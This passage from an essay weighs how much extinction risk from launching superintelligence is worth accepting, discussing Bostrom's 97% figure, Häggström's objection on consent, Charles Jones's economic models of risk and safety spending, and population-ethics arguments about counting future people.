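Bostrom is right that the two cases differ, but neither deaths nor life-years can capture the difference, because both cases have the same expected number of deaths, about 8 billion, and the same expected life-years. A prioritarian formula that adds up people's weighted lifetimes cannot distinguish them either. To prefer one case to the other, an analyst has to include something else, such as inequality between people, the wrongness of killing or the survival of humanity.

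Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for leaving out what people want. Many care about future generations, and he suspects that most would turn down a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% risk of everyone dying. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, promoting the bold claim that humanity should hurry but retreating, when challenged, to the modest claim that hurrying follows from one particular moral view.

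Bostrom faced a similar criticism in the online discussion. He replied that he would not endorse the view as a complete account of what matters, but that it may be part of one, and that it makes sense to study the parts separately. He noted that the paper's title refers to existing people and that he had worked out the consequences of caring about future generations in earlier papers. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future.

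Studying one moral view at a time is reasonable, but the comparison with surgery makes the lack of consent hard to ignore. A patient chooses the operation and bears the risk, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on billions of people who had not agreed to it. Counting deaths or life-years cannot settle whether that is permissible.

### Longer lives in economic models

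In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones studies the same trade-off with money included. He starts from an American value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million, which makes a year of life worth about six times average yearly consumption. He then supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone.

The highest existential risk worth taking for growth alone is 4.9%, if extra consumption loses its value at a fairly standard rate as people get richer. Even infinite consumption would raise this only to 7.1%, because there is a limit to how much good more consumption can do. But if AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the highest risk worth taking rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as existential risk, so an extra year of life can directly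 make up for a year lost, while more money does little for someone who is already rich.

Jones's 29% is much lower than Bostrom's 97%, mainly because Jones assumes a smaller gain in life expectancy. He halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, while Bostrom multiplies it by 35. Jones also discounts future years by 1%. At that rate, 200 years are worth only a third more than 100, which alone would justify a risk of 25%, and faster growth accounts for the rest of the 29%.

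In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks how much to spend on making AI safer if its development goes ahead anyway. He reasons that at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's economic output per person. In his main example, the United States should spend 15.8% of its output on reducing the risk every year for ten years. The average over 10 million simulations with other assumptions is 8.1%, but in a third of them the best amount is nothing, because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce.

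The choice between a constant value per death and a constant value per year hardly matters here, since everyone would die and the average victim would have about 40 years left. Jones uses both. For a catastrophe ten years away, he lowers the value of today's 40-year-old's life to $7.5 million because that person would then have only 30 years left.

Jones acknowledges a large omission in the 2023 model. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's own risk is the same in both cases. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse.

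### People not yet born

People who are never born do not die, so neither a death count nor an ordinary count of life-years lost can include them. *Against person affecting views* (2009) describes a world in which everyone becomes sterile and humanity dies out after the last person's natural death. The sterility causes no deaths and no loss of life-years, yet most people would call the outcome a catastrophe.

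If everyone died, future people would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss to anyone. *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius 2009) defines the person-affecting restriction as the claim that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. On the simplest reading, people who never exist have lost nothing. *A non identity dilemma for person affecting views* describes the intuition that declining to create a happy person leaves nobody worse off, and the opposing intuition that future lives could contain the same love, knowledge and achievement that make present lives worth living.

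If future people count, they soon account for most of the life-years lost to extinction. About 130 million babies are born each year, and at 73 years each they will live about 9.5 billion life-years. Extinction would therefore take as many life-years from the people due to be born in the next 35 years as from everyone alive today. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley imagines a future of 10^17 good lives. A $4,500 donation that raised humanity's chance of surviving this century by 1 in 10^16 would then save ten lives in expectation, while the same donation to a malaria charity would save one child. The numbers are hypothetical, and nobody can measure such a small change in risk.

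Counting future people also changes Bostrom's 97% figure. The table includes their life-years on both sides of his comparison, assuming that births continue at the present rate and that superintelligence does not lengthen future people's lives.

| Future births counted | Highest risk worth taking |
| --- | --- |
| None | 97% |
| Next 100 years | 90% |
| Next 1,000 years | 53% |
| Next 10,000 years | 11% |
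| Next million years | 0.1% |

The second assumption is doubtful because a treatment for ageing would presumably help later generations too. If they also lived 1,400 years instead of 73, the highest acceptable risk would stay near 95% however many of them the analyst counted. Jones finds the same effect. When he gives the future much more weight, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 3% if AI does not reduce death rates but rises to 91% if it does.

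Both calculations compare launching now with never launching. If people can also launch later, a delay takes almost nothing from future generations and gives them a better chance of existing. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. Waiting one year lowers it to 18%, and that two-point drop adds 26 billion expected lives, counting births over the next 10,000 years. About 62 million people would die during that year. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile on this view if they make extinction less likely. The case for waiting fails if the delay adds as much risk as it removes, for instance by leaving people exposed longer to engineered pandemics, or if a temporary pause becomes a permanent ban.
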